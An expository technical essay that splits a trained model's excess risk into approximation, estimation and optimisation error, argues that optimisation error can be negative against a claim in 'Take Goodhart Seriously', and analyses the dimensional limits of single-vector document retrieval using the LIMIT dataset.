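# Approximation, Estimation and Optimisation Errors in Machine Learning, and Why Trained Systems Do Not Exactly Meet Their Objectives

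## The three errors and what they rule out

In machine learning, a developer chooses an objective, which is a number that scores how well a model performs, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to improve that number. The developer does not write the rules that lead from an input to an output. Spam filters, chess programs and language models are made this way. Some objectives are losses, which training should minimise, and others are rewards, which it should maximise. Changing the sign turns one into the other, so theorists mostly work with losses.

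A trained model usually does worse on its own objective than the best possible model would, which is a reason to doubt common descriptions such as "a game-playing program maximises its score". Statistical learning theorists, who study what a learner can infer from a limited number of examples, divide the shortfall into three parts. Approximation error comes from the limits of the kind of model used, estimation error from the limits of the data, and optimisation error from a training algorithm that does not find the model that fits the data best. Maier, Maier and David (2025) concluded in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that, because of these errors, a trained model almost surely does not satisfy its objective, however well the developer has specified it. Whether that follows depends on some definitions and on one sign in an equation.

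### Loss, risk and noise

A loss function compares one output of a model with the correct answer and gives a number, larger for worse outputs. The squared loss is the square of the difference, so a model that predicts 7 when the answer is 5 has a loss of 4. The zero-one loss, for tasks where the model picks a label, is 0 for the right label and 1 for a wrong one. The logarithmic loss, which developers use to train language models, applies when the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

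The developer wants a low population risk, which is the average loss over the whole distribution of cases the model is meant for. For most tasks nobody can compute it, because nobody has all the cases. The developer can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the training examples. The standard theory assumes that these examples are drawn independently from that full distribution of cases.

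The training algorithm searches within a model class, the set of functions that an architecture can compute as its parameters vary. If the architecture is the formula a + bx, the class is the set of straight lines. If it is a neural network with a fixed layout, the class contains the function produced by each setting of the network's weights. The Bayes optimum is the function with the lowest population risk among all functions, including those outside the model class. Under squared loss, it outputs the average of the correct answers for each input, and under zero-one loss, it outputs the most probable label.

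Even the Bayes optimum can have a risk above zero, because the input may not determine the answer. Suppose rain follows on 70 per cent of the days that look like today. The best forecast is then 0.70, and its average logarithmic loss is about 0.61. A model that forecasts 0.90 has an average loss of about 0.76, of which 0.61 is noise that no model could remove and 0.15 comes from the model's error. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) sets out this split for all strictly proper losses, which are those whose expected value is lowest only when the prediction matches the true distribution. The risk of any prediction is the Bayes risk plus a divergence, a distance-like quantity that is zero only when the two match. With logarithmic loss, the Bayes risk is the entropy of the true distribution.

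Excess risk is the population risk of the trained model minus that of the Bayes optimum, so it excludes the error caused by noise in the task. A model that often guesses the next word of a text wrongly may still be close to optimal, because several words could often come next. Similarly, an image classifier may mislabel a photograph because it is too blurred for anyone to label. Mistakes are therefore weak evidence of excess risk unless one also knows how much noise the task contains.

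### How the excess risk splits

Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who founded statistical learning theory, split the excess risk into approximation and estimation error in the 1970s. They assumed that training finds the function in the class with the lowest empirical risk, called the empirical risk minimiser. For many models, finding it takes too much computation. In *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, Bottou and Bousquet (2007) also argued that there is little point in minimising the empirical risk very accurately, because it only approximates the population risk. They let the algorithm stop once its empirical risk is within some tolerance of the minimum, and added an optimisation error to account for the difference. They used this mainly to work out how best to use a fixed amount of computation.

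The derivation takes two lines. Write R(f) for the population risk of a function f. The excess risk is

R(trained model) − R(Bayes optimum).

Now add and subtract the risks of two reference functions, the best function in the class (the one with the lowest population risk) and the empirical risk minimiser. Nothing changes in total, and the terms regroup as

R(trained model) − R(Bayes optimum)
= [R(best in class) − R(Bayes optimum)] (approximation error)
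\+ [R(empirical risk minimiser) − R(best in class)] (estimation error)
\+ [R(trained model) − R(empirical risk minimiser)] (optimisation error).

Bottou and Bousquet average each bracketed term over the random choice of training set. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, write the same identity for a single training set and point out that it holds for any loss. The identity involves only addition and subtraction, so it holds without assumptions about the data or the model.

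Approximation error cannot be negative, because no function has a lower risk than the Bayes optimum. Estimation error cannot be negative either, because the empirical risk minimiser belongs to the class and so cannot have a lower population risk than the best function in it. Optimisation error can be positive or negative, because it compares two members of the class, and neither need have the lowest population risk.

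Developers reduce each of the three errors in a different way. Approximation error does not depend on the data, and it falls when the developer moves to a larger class that contains the old one. Estimation error depends on which examples are in the training sample. According to Bottou and Bousquet, it typically shrinks at a rate between 1/n and 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so four times the data cuts it to between a quarter and a half of its previous size. But it tends to grow with the size of the class. Brown and Ali compare this to testing many hypotheses at once, because among very many candidates, some poor ones will fit a small sample well by luck. For a fixed amount of data, a larger class therefore usually lowers approximation error but raises estimation error. Optimisation error depends on the algorithm and how long it runs.

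Brown and Ali showed that approximation error differs from bias, and estimation error from variance, although they found numerous publications that equate them. Bias measures how far the average prediction, taken over many possible training sets, lies from the Bayes optimum. Variance measures how much the individual predictions scatter around that average. The terms differ because an average of models can lie outside the model class. For instance, a regression stump is a function with a single step, but the average of two stumps can have two steps and fit the data better than any stump does. In Brown and Ali's experiment with regression trees, the bias reached zero beyond a depth of 6 while the approximation error was still positive. Using bias to measure what the trees could represent would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that they were adequate to the task.

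### A straight line fitted to a parabola

We can calculate each error in a small example. Suppose the correct answer is y = x², x is distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and the loss is squared error. There is no noise, so the Bayes optimum is x² and has zero risk, which makes excess risk equal to population risk. The model class is the set of straight lines a + bx.

The population risk of a line is the average of (x² − a − bx)². Over this interval the averages of x and x³ are 0, the average of x² is 1/3 and that of x⁴ is 1/5. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

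R(a, b) = (a − 1/3)² + b²/3 + 4/45.

The two squares are both zero when a = 1/3 and b = 0, so the best line is flat, at a height of 1/3. Its risk, 4/45, is the approximation error. No amount of data and no better algorithm can give a straight line a lower risk.

Suppose the developer has two training examples, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both are correct, since they lie on the parabola. The line y = x passes through them exactly, so its empirical risk is zero and it is the empirical risk minimiser. Its population risk is 24/45. The estimation error is the excess over the best line's population risk, which is 20/45, or five times the approximation error. Both examples come from the right-hand half of the interval, where the parabola rises, so the fitted line slopes upward even though the parabola falls in the left-hand half.

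Suppose the algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the empirical risk fastest. It starts from the flat line a = b = 0. There the gradient of the mean squared loss is −1 in both a and b, so a step of size 0.5 leads to a = b = 0.5. This line has a population risk of 9/45. If the developer stops here, the optimisation error is 9/45 − 24/45 = −15/45. It is negative because this line has a lower population risk than the line that minimises the empirical risk. The three errors are 4/45, 20/45 and −15/45, and they add up to the excess risk of 9/45.

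Failing to minimise the training risk can also increase the population risk. A first step of size 1 overshoots to a = b = 1, where the population risk is 39/45, and stopping there would give an optimisation error of +15/45.

| Function | Empirical risk | Population risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes optimum, y = x² | 0 | 0 |
| Best line, y = 1/3 | 0.278 | 4/45 |
| Starting line, y = 0 | 0.5 | 9/45 |
| After one step of 0.5, y = 0.5 + 0.5x | 0.125 | 9/45 |
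| After two steps of 0.5, y = 0.25 + 0.5x | 0.0625 | about 8.1/45 |
| Empirical risk minimiser, y = x | 0 | 24/45 |
| After one step of 1, y = 1 + x | 1 | 39/45 |

In the table, the starting line already has a population risk of 9/45, and the first training step does not improve on it. The second step lowers it slightly. From the third step on, the population risk rises towards 24/45 while the empirical risk keeps falling towards zero. A developer who watched only the empirical risk would see steady progress throughout.

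### The Objective Satisfaction Assumption

Maier and colleagues coined the term Objective Satisfaction Assumption for the belief that training yields a model that is optimal for its stated objective. Formally, the assumption is that the trained model minimises the population objective over all functions, not only those in the model class, so its excess risk is zero. They intend the definition to cover every kind of training, including reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

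Maier and colleagues distinguish the failure of the Objective Satisfaction Assumption from misspecification, which is a difference between the stated objective and what the developer wants. A recommendation system whose objective is the number of clicks is misspecified if its developer wants satisfied readers. On their account, the assumption would still fail if the developer had written down exactly the right objective. They also use Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measures once it is optimised) to argue for a limit on how hard developers should optimise general-purpose AI systems.

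Their case against the assumption rests on the three-term decomposition. They evaluate every term on the population objective, as Bottou and Bousquet do, but they mark all three terms as nonnegative and conclude that the assumption holds "if and only if all three are zero". That conclusion relies on the marks, since nonnegative numbers sum to zero only when each is zero. The mark on the optimisation error is wrong, because the line after one gradient step shows that this error can be negative.

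Because the optimisation error can be negative, it can cancel the other errors completely. Suppose the correct answer is +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin, whatever the input, and the model class consists of constant predictions. Under squared loss, a constant c has a population risk of 1 + c². The Bayes optimum is c = 0, and its risk of 1 is entirely due to noise. The developer draws one training example, which is +1. The empirical risk minimiser is then c = 1, with a risk of 2, so the estimation error is 1. If training starts from c = 0 and the developer halts it before the first step, the resulting model has a risk of 1, so the optimisation error is −1. The approximation error is 0. The three errors sum to zero, so the model is exactly optimal for its objective even though two of them are nonzero. A training example of −1 would give the same errors, so averaging over training sets does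 not change the result.

The example is artificial, but one exception is enough to refute an "if and only if" claim. The trained model belongs to the model class, so its population risk cannot be lower than that of the best function in the class. Estimation error and optimisation error therefore sum to zero or more, and the excess risk is at least as large as the approximation error. So the Objective Satisfaction Assumption holds if and only if the approximation error is zero and the other two errors sum to zero, even if neither of those two is zero.

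This means that only a nonzero approximation error is enough on its own to falsify the assumption, although Maier and colleagues write that any single nonzero term is enough. They have a reason to think approximation error is never zero in practice. Universal approximation theorems guarantee that neural networks can approximate a broad class of functions to any precision only if the networks can grow without limit, and real networks are finite. This inference is hard to dispute for something like the distribution of English text, but it is weaker for a task with a finite list of cases or an exact rule, which a finite model may be able to represent exactly.

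Developers also could not count on exact cancellation, since they would need to know the population risk to stop training at the right moment. So for most large systems, the practical conclusion of Maier and colleagues still holds: the trained model is not exactly optimal. However, not every departure from the empirical minimum adds to the shortfall. Maier and colleagues give early stopping as an example of an optimisation error that developers accept deliberately. Early stopping means ending training before the empirical risk has reached its minimum. Developers commonly do this because it lowers the population risk, and when it does, the optimisation error is negative.

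Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* that gradient descent can send the population risk to infinity while it lowers the empirical risk. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability for one of two labels. They studied the case where there are at least as many weights as training examples and the labels contain a constant amount of noise. With that many weights, some setting of them reproduces every training label, including the noisy ones. Doubling those weights makes the model more confident in the same labels, which lowers the empirical risk further, so the risk has no finite minimiser and gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. The model still makes mistakes on new cases, with increasing confidence.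 Because the logarithmic loss of a confident mistake has no upper limit, the population risk goes to infinity.

If gradient descent stops at a suitable moment, however, the excess risk shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows, for every problem of this type. Strictly, the optimisation error is undefined here, because there is no empirical risk minimiser to compare with, but the stopped model still outperforms the fully trained one by a margin that grows without limit. The guarantee assumes that the stopping time is chosen with knowledge of the true weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a practical algorithm and present the result as a statement about what a well-tuned stopping time can achieve. Developers approximate such tuning by checking the model on examples kept out of training.

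A model with an excess risk of one billionth violates the assumption that trained models exactly meet their objectives, and so does a model that has learned nothing. A user therefore learns very little from knowing that the assumption fails until someone has measured by how much and where.

Maier and colleagues also include more in estimation error than the standard theory does. They count biased training data under it, and they link it to failures on inputs unlike any in the training data, such as when a vision model recognises insects on foliage but misses them against other backgrounds. If such backgrounds are common in use and missing from the training data, this is distribution shift, a difference between the cases met in training and in use. It is better to treat distribution shift separately from estimation error, because the two have different remedies. More examples from the same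 source reduce estimation error, but they won't help the model recognise insects against other backgrounds if every new photograph also shows foliage.

### Measuring optimisation error on the training data

The sign in the decomposition by Maier and colleagues may come from a convention under which optimisation error is never negative. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the theory, defines optimisation error as the empirical risk of the trained model minus the lowest empirical risk in the class. This difference cannot be negative because the trained model is itself in the class. An earlier paper, *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (2018), uses the same kind of empirical gap. On this measure, the line y = 0.5 + 0.5x has an optimisation error of +0.125, even though it has a lower population risk than the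 empirical risk minimiser.

The price is that the errors no longer add up to the excess risk. To get from the empirical risk back to the population risk, Jiao and colleagues use a statistical error, which is the largest gap between the two risks for any function in the class. The argument runs in three steps:

1. The population risk of the trained model is at most its empirical risk plus the statistical error.
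2. Its empirical risk is the lowest in the class plus the optimisation error, and so at most the empirical risk of the best function in the class plus the optimisation error.
3. The empirical risk of that best function is at most its population risk plus the statistical error.

The excess risk is at most the approximation error, plus twice the statistical error, plus the optimisation error. This bound can be loose. If the parabola example is restricted to lines with a and b between 0 and 1, the largest gap is finite. It is 24/45, for the line y = x. For the line after one gradient step, the bound is 4/45 + 48/45 + 0.125, or about 1.28, while the true excess risk is 0.2.

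Theorists accept the looseness because the bound holds for whatever function the algorithm returns, and because they can hope to control each part of it. The optimisation error is still hard to control because the empirical risk of a neural network is generally not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights. Jiao and colleagues point out that an algorithm may stop at a point where the slope is zero but the risk is far above its lowest value. Many of the analyses they review set the optimisation error to zero and describe the empirical risk minimiser without addressing how to compute it. Their guarantees apply to a trained network only if we also assume that training succeeded.

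The three errors can therefore be soundly measured in two ways. Measured on the population, they sum exactly to the excess risk, and the optimisation error can be positive or negative. If they are measured on the training data instead, the optimisation error is never negative, but the sum is only an upper bound on the excess risk. *Take Goodhart Seriously* combines the exact sum with an optimisation error that is never negative, and no definition gives both. From here on, optimisation error means the population version.

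### Objectives that training does meet

Maier and colleagues accept that the Objective Satisfaction Assumption would hold in an idealised setting with unrestricted models, the true distribution and unlimited computing power. Small problems can in effect meet these conditions with very little data and computation. If the target in the straight-line example had been a straight line, two exact points would have determined it, and solving two equations would have found it with all three errors at zero, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

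Policy iteration is a standard method for decision problems in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and the developer knows in advance what every action does and what reward it brings. A policy is a table that lists one action for each state. The method computes the exact long-run reward of the current policy, changes the action in any state where another would do better, and repeats until no such state remains.

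In an example with two states, A and B, staying in A earns a reward of 1 per step, staying in B earns 2, and moving between them earns nothing. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. The method starts with the policy of always staying, which is worth 10 from A and 20 from B. Moving from A would be worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is more than 10, so the method changes the policy to move from A to B. Moving from B would be worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the policy still stays in B. The new policy is worth 18 from A and 20 from B. The next check finds no improvement (staying in A for one more step would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 18 = 17.2), so the method stops.

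The result is exactly optimal, as it would be for any problem of this kind. The table can represent every policy that picks one action per state, and some such policy is optimal, so there is no approximation error. The developer knows the rules and does not have to infer them from a sample, so there is no estimation error. Each round yields a strictly better policy until none exists, and there are only finitely many policies, so the search ends at the best one and there is no optimisation error. The method visits only a few policies, so their number is not an obstacle in itself, even though a problem with 2 actions and 300 states has more policies than there are atoms in the observable universe. The number of states does limit the method. A game such as chess has far too many for any table, and once a developer replaces the table with a neural network, approximation error can return.

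A system may also miss its training objective and still give its users exactly what they need. In the logistic regression example, if training ends with every weight at twice its true value, the model is overconfident and predicts about 0.84 where the true probability is 0.70. Its excess logarithmic risk is positive, so it violates the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. But the label it picks depends only on the sign of the weighted sum, which doubling the weights doesn't change, so every decision agrees with the Bayes optimum for zero-one loss. Wu and colleagues note more generally that the zero-one error is insensitive to the overall size of the weights.

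They also give a bound for scores whose errors can change the predicted label. If the labels follow a logistic model, the excess zero-one error is at most the square root of twice the excess logarithmic risk. An excess logarithmic risk of 0.0002 thus allows at most 2 additional wrong labels in every 100 cases. No such bound holds in the other direction, since a model can have a very large logarithmic risk and still label nearly everything as well as possible. How much an inexact score matters depends on what people do with it. A spam filter that sorts messages by the more probable label sorts them the same way if a probability of 0.70 is reported as 0.84, but an insurer who set premiums from the reported probability would charge the wrong price.

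## Document search with fixed-length vectors

A search engine can have the exact objective of returning all the relevant documents for each query and no others. Researchers often score search engines by recall, the share of a query's relevant documents that appear in the results. *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity* (2026) points out that recall equals precision (the share of the results that are relevant) if every query has two relevant documents and the engine returns two. Perfect recall then means the engine has met its objective. Its population risk is one minus the average recall over all the queries it is meant for.

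Many search engines use an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a fixed-length list of numbers called a vector. The vector's length, called its dimension, rarely exceeds 4,096. The operator runs the network once on every document and stores the vectors. When a query arrives, the network turns it into a vector of the same length. The engine then scores each document by the inner product of the two vectors, which it computes by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, and returns the documents with the highest scores. This is fast even with millions of documents, but the network computes each document's vector before any query arrives, so the engine has to use the same vector for every query.

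### Results that no query can produce

The fixed length of the vectors limits which sets of documents a query can rank highest. Suppose each vector is a single number and three documents have the vectors 1, 2 and 3. A positive query ranks them 3, 2, 1 and a negative query ranks them 1, 2, 3, so no query ranks the middle document first.

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and, as in nearly all current search models, length 1. The documents then lie on a circle, and those closest in direction to the query score highest, so the top two are always neighbours on the circle. Among 46 documents, only 46 of the 1,035 pairs are neighbours, so no query can retrieve any of the other 989 pairs as its top two.

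A better network does not remove this limit. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction*, Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini (2026) studied models that predict missing facts in a database and score candidates by the same inner product. They point out that the list of scores lies in a space with as many dimensions as the vectors have, whatever network produces the query vector. If users need sets of documents that no scores in this space can select, the shortfall is approximation error.

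The number of dimensions a model needs depends on what the developer requires of it. Badreddine and colleagues proved that a model needs at least n − 1 dimensions to be able to rank n candidates in every possible order, or 49,999 dimensions for 50,000 documents. A search engine's task is easier because it only has to rank the relevant documents above the rest, in any order.

### A lower bound on the dimension

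In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) asked how many dimensions a model needs if every set of k documents out of n is to be the exact result of some query. They required a margin γ, meaning that each relevant document outscores each irrelevant one by at least 2γ. Without a margin, small errors in the vectors could change the results. Their proof compares volumes:

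1. Take two different sets of k documents. Some document i is only in the first set and some document j only in the second. One query must score i above j by 2γ, and the other must score j above i by 2γ. For vectors of length 1, this forces the two query vectors to be at least 2γ apart.
2. Balls of radius γ around all the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ.
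3. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such balls fit.

The number of sets is therefore at most (1 + 1/γ)^d, which gives

d ≥ log(number of sets of k documents) / log(1 + 1/γ).

Weller and colleagues set γ to 0.1, which they consider roughly standard for models in use. With 50,000 documents and k = 2, there are about 1.25 billion pairs, and the formula gives a minimum of 9 dimensions. With a million documents and k = 1,000, the minimum is 3,296. They conclude that the bound can already exceed the number of dimensions used in practice, since vectors in web-scale search usually have fewer than 1,000.

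The large figures require a margin that no model could achieve. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best margin with unlimited dimensions is about 1/(2√k). Giving each document its own coordinate comes close to this limit. The query puts 1/√k on each relevant document's coordinate, so relevant documents score 1/√k, all others score 0, and the margin is half the gap. The best margin is about 0.35 for k = 2 but only about 0.016 for k = 1,000. A margin of 0.1 is therefore impossible for k = 1,000 in any dimension, and the figure of 3,296 does not show that longer vectors would solve the problem. Where a margin of 0.1 is possible, the bound is modest. For example, a million documents with k = 10 require at least 52 dimensions.

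### Optimising the vectors directly

A lower bound does not show how many dimensions are enough, so Weller and colleagues tested this by removing the neural network and letting gradient descent adjust the query and document vectors directly. They included a query for every pair of documents and trained on the same queries they tested on. They took this as the best case for any embedding model, since a real model also has to compute its vectors from text. For each number of dimensions, they added documents one at a time until training no longer produced perfect results.

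Training first failed to represent all pairs of documents at about 14 documents in 5 dimensions, 47 in 12 dimensions and 626 in 45 dimensions. Extrapolating a cubic curve fitted to these points gives limits of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. The paper concludes from this that even the largest vectors in use cannot represent all pairs of documents at web scale.

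### The LIMIT dataset

To test real search models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two documents contain the answer. All the answers come from a pool of 46 documents, because 46 is the smallest number that yields at least 1,000 pairs. The queries therefore cover nearly every pair in the pool. A small version of LIMIT contains only these 46 documents.

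The tested models include several with one vector per text and two of other kinds. GTE-ModernColBERT stores a vector for each word or word fragment and adds up the best matches between the query's vectors and the document's. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores documents by the words they share with the query.

| Model | Representation | LIMIT, recall in top 2 (%) | LIMIT, recall in top 100 (%) | Small version, recall in top 2 (%) |
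|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | one vector, 4,096 dimensions | 3.0 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | one vector, 4,096 dimensions | 2.4 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | one vector, 3,072 dimensions | 1.6 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | one vector, 4,096 dimensions | 0.8 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | many vectors | 23.1 | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 | shared words | 85.7 | 93.6 | 97.8 |

These scores are very low for questions a person could answer by looking for one phrase. Qwen3 Embedding had the best score of the six single-vector models on BEIR, a standard collection of search tests, but came second to last on LIMIT. Good results on ordinary queries therefore do little to guarantee good results on queries that combine documents in new ways. Keyword search doesn't always solve the problem either. When the researchers replaced the items in the documents of LIMIT's small version with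 synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89 per cent, and it did worse than most of the single-vector models.

Operators often retrieve more documents than they need and have a slower model read and reorder them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the text of the 46 documents in the small version of the dataset. But the slower model can only reorder the documents that the first stage retrieves. On the full dataset, the best single-vector model's top 100 results contained less than a fifth of the relevant documents.

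### Five dimensions in exact arithmetic

The first version of the paper by Weller and colleagues derived its limit from the sign rank, which mathematicians had studied since the 1980s. A table can record the relevance of each document to each query, with +1 for relevant and −1 for irrelevant. The sign rank of this table is the smallest dimension in which query and document vectors can be chosen so that every inner product has the same sign as its table entry. With such vectors, all relevant documents score above zero and all others below it.

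In the revised paper, Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the sign rank for all sets of k documents was already known from 1985 work by Alon, Frankl and Rödl, and that it depends only on k. Adding documents does not increase it once there are more than about 3k. Bangachev and colleagues give its value as 2k + 1, so for pairs (k = 2), five dimensions are enough to separate every pair from all the other documents, however many there are.

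The construction gives each document a position t on a line and the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). If the query vector lists the five coefficients of a polynomial of degree four, its inner product with a document's vector is the polynomial's value at t. Such a polynomial can cross zero four times, which is enough to make it positive at any two chosen documents and negative at all the others.

For instance, if five documents are at t = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a query should retrieve the second and fourth, a suitable polynomial is −(t − 1.5)(t − 2.5)(t − 3.5)(t − 4.5), which crosses zero on either side of t = 2 and t = 4. Its coefficients, starting with the constant term, form the query vector (−59.0625, 93, −51.5, 12, −1). The second document has the vector (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), so its score is −59.0625 + 186 − 206 + 96 − 16 = 0.9375. The five scores are about −6.56, 0.94, −0.56, 0.94 and −6.56, so the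 second and fourth documents score highest. The same method works for 50,000 documents, and scaling the vectors to length 1 does not change the sign of any score.

However, the scores become extremely close. For n evenly spaced documents, Bangachev and colleagues proved that the construction has a margin of more than (2n)^(−2k) × (2k)^(−1/4). With k = 2 and n = 50,000, this bound is about 7 × 10⁻²¹. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors could easily exceed differences of that size. For this reason, Weller and colleagues say the construction is not feasible in practice.

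The known construction guarantees a margin of only 7 × 10⁻²¹, but a better arrangement in five dimensions may exist. By the volume argument, the margin can be at most about 0.015 with five dimensions and 50,000 documents. The sign rank therefore cannot explain why models with thousands of dimensions fail on LIMIT, and the remaining question is how many dimensions are needed for a usable margin.

### Dimensions for a usable margin

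Bangachev and colleagues proved that a model can come close to the best possible margin with a number of dimensions proportional to k log n. They start from an arrangement with the best margin in many dimensions and randomly project the document vectors into fewer. A random projection roughly preserves the lengths of a limited number of vectors, which they choose so that suitable query vectors must still exist after the projection. They also proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is necessary, so the required number cannot grow much more slowly than k log n.

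Going from 50,000 documents to 50 billion multiplies log n by only about 2.3, whereas the cubic curve of Weller and colleagues would require roughly 100 times as many dimensions. The theorem leaves a constant factor unspecified, so it cannot be used to choose the dimension for a given collection. But it does make it implausible that thousands of dimensions would be too few to represent every pair of documents.

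The result of the experiment with directly optimised vectors also depended on the training loss. Weller and colleagues had used InfoNCE, a common loss for search models, which converts a query's scores into probabilities that sum to one over the documents and penalises low probability on the relevant ones. Bangachev and colleagues compared it with a sigmoid loss, which treats every combination of a query and a document as a separate yes-or-no question. They used up to 240 documents with k = 2 and trained for 100,000 steps. With InfoNCE, the dimension needed rose with the number of documents, as in the earlier experiment, where 240 documents needed about 29 dimensions. With the sigmoid loss, it stayed close to 5 as the number of documents grew.

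The two losses differ in how well they match the objective. Under the sigmoid loss, each question answered wrongly adds at least log 2, or about 0.69, and no question adds a negative amount. If the total is below 0.69, every query therefore separates its relevant documents from the rest. InfoNCE gives no such guarantee when a query has several relevant documents. Suppose two relevant documents score 0.8 and 0.7 and all others score much lower. The results are perfect, but if training multiplies the scores by 100 before converting them to probabilities, the second document receives a probability of about 0.00005 and a penalty of about 10. With equal scores, the penalty would be about 0.69 per document. InfoNCE thus pushes the scores of relevant documents together, which the objective does not require. Weller and colleagues' printed formula instead adds the relevant documents' probabilities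 before taking the logarithm. That loss can be close to zero even when one of the two relevant documents ranks low.

The failures in this experiment were due to optimisation error, measured on the retrieval objective. There was no estimation error, because the training and test queries were the same and covered every pair. Approximation error does not explain the failures at these sizes either, because a perfect solution exists in five dimensions and the sigmoid runs came close to that number. If we take InfoNCE as the stated objective instead of retrieval, at least part of the shortfall counts as misspecification, since a lower InfoNCE loss need not mean better results.

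InfoNCE may still be a better choice than a sigmoid loss for real models. Bangachev and colleagues tested only free vectors, and Weller and colleagues report that developers of text models rarely use sigmoid losses because they perform worse.

### What universal approximation theorems guarantee

A real search model must also compute the right query vector from text, and the universal approximation theorems apply to this step. According to Jiao and colleagues, the classical theorems show that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region to any precision. The activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each neuron applies, can be any continuous function that is not a polynomial.

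The theorems guarantee this only if the developer can make the network as large as needed, and they do not give the number of neurons required.

By Barron's theorem from the 1990s, the root-mean-square error falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of neurons, so four times as many neurons halve the error, whatever the number of inputs. The theorem applies to functions that satisfy a condition on their Fourier transform, which roughly limits how much they oscillate at high frequencies. The constant of proportionality depends on the function, so the rate alone does not give the error of any particular network.

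The guarantees are much weaker for functions known only to be smooth. Jiao and colleagues cite a result by Yarotsky in which the error scales as the number of parameters to the power −s/d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of inputs and s is the number of derivatives the function has. With one derivative, halving the guaranteed error takes about 1,000 times as many parameters for 10 inputs and about 10³⁰ times as many for 100 inputs.

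The margin determines how precise a search model must be. If all vectors have length 1, an error in the query vector smaller than the margin cannot move any document across the threshold. A margin of 0.35 allows a fairly crude approximation, while the five-dimensional construction for 50,000 documents would require the network to be accurate to about 7 × 10⁻²¹. By Barron's rate, the extra precision corresponds to more than 10³⁹ times as many neurons. Using more dimensions is therefore useful even where five are enough in principle, because it can widen the margin and so reduce the precision the network needs.

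A larger network cannot compensate for vectors with too few dimensions. The theorems cover only the function that maps a query to its vector, not the engine's subsequent ranking by inner product. With two-dimensional vectors, even a perfect network can retrieve only 46 of the 1,035 pairs.

### Which error explains the failures on LIMIT

The sign-rank bound for k = 2 is five dimensions, and the models tested on LIMIT have between 1,024 and 4,096. Weller and colleagues still present LIMIT as a realistic case of their theoretical limit, and others have repeated this reading. For example, the survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) treats the failure of leading models on LIMIT as evidence for the bound.

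An experiment by Weller and colleagues puts a much tighter limit on the approximation error. They further trained a search model with 1,024-dimensional vectors in two separate ways. After training on similar queries about other items, its recall in the top two results on LIMIT was 1.0 per cent. After training on LIMIT's own test queries, it was 96.5 per cent. The second model is useless for new queries, but it proves that the model class contains a function with that recall on these queries. If LIMIT's 1,000 queries are the whole population, approximation error therefore accounts for at most 3.5 of the 99 percentage points by which the first model falls short of perfect recall. Even with 32 dimensions, training on the test queries gave a recall of 85.5 per cent.

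This calculation covers only the 1,000 queries. A model meant for every possible question about the 50,000 people would have to place many more pairs correctly, and a good fit to those queries does not show that it could. Computing the exact sign rank of a general relevance table is also impractical, so researchers usually have only upper and lower bounds on the dimension that a task requires.

In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept a model's document vectors fixed and computed, separately for each query, a vector that separates the relevant documents from the others as well as possible. These vectors gave a recall of at least 95 per cent on nearly all of 20 datasets, which included standard search tests as well as LIMIT. Recall with query vectors produced by trained networks rarely exceeded 50 per cent. This rules out the document vectors as the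 main obstacle on those datasets. It does not quite rule out approximation error in the network that encodes the queries, because a good vector could exist for each query even if no single network of that size could produce them all.

Wikum and colleagues trained a newer search model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, on some of the LIMIT queries. It learned these perfectly, but its recall on held-out queries was only 6.8 per cent, although all 46 relevant documents had occurred in training. GTE-ModernColBERT, trained on the same task, had a held-out recall of 99.8 per cent. The training queries therefore contained enough information for a model that compares texts word by word, but not for one that compresses each text into a single vector.

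When a network fits the training queries perfectly but fails on new ones, the split between estimation error and optimisation error depends on which empirical risk minimiser is used as the reference. A large network usually has many settings that fit all the training queries. All of them minimise the empirical risk, but their population risks may differ widely. If the reference is the setting that training returned, all the error beyond approximation error is estimation error. If the reference is the minimiser that does best on new queries, some of that error counts as optimisation error, because training ended at a worse minimiser. Wikum and colleagues also proved that for some search tasks a good small network exists but a broad class of training methods cannot find it in a reasonable time.

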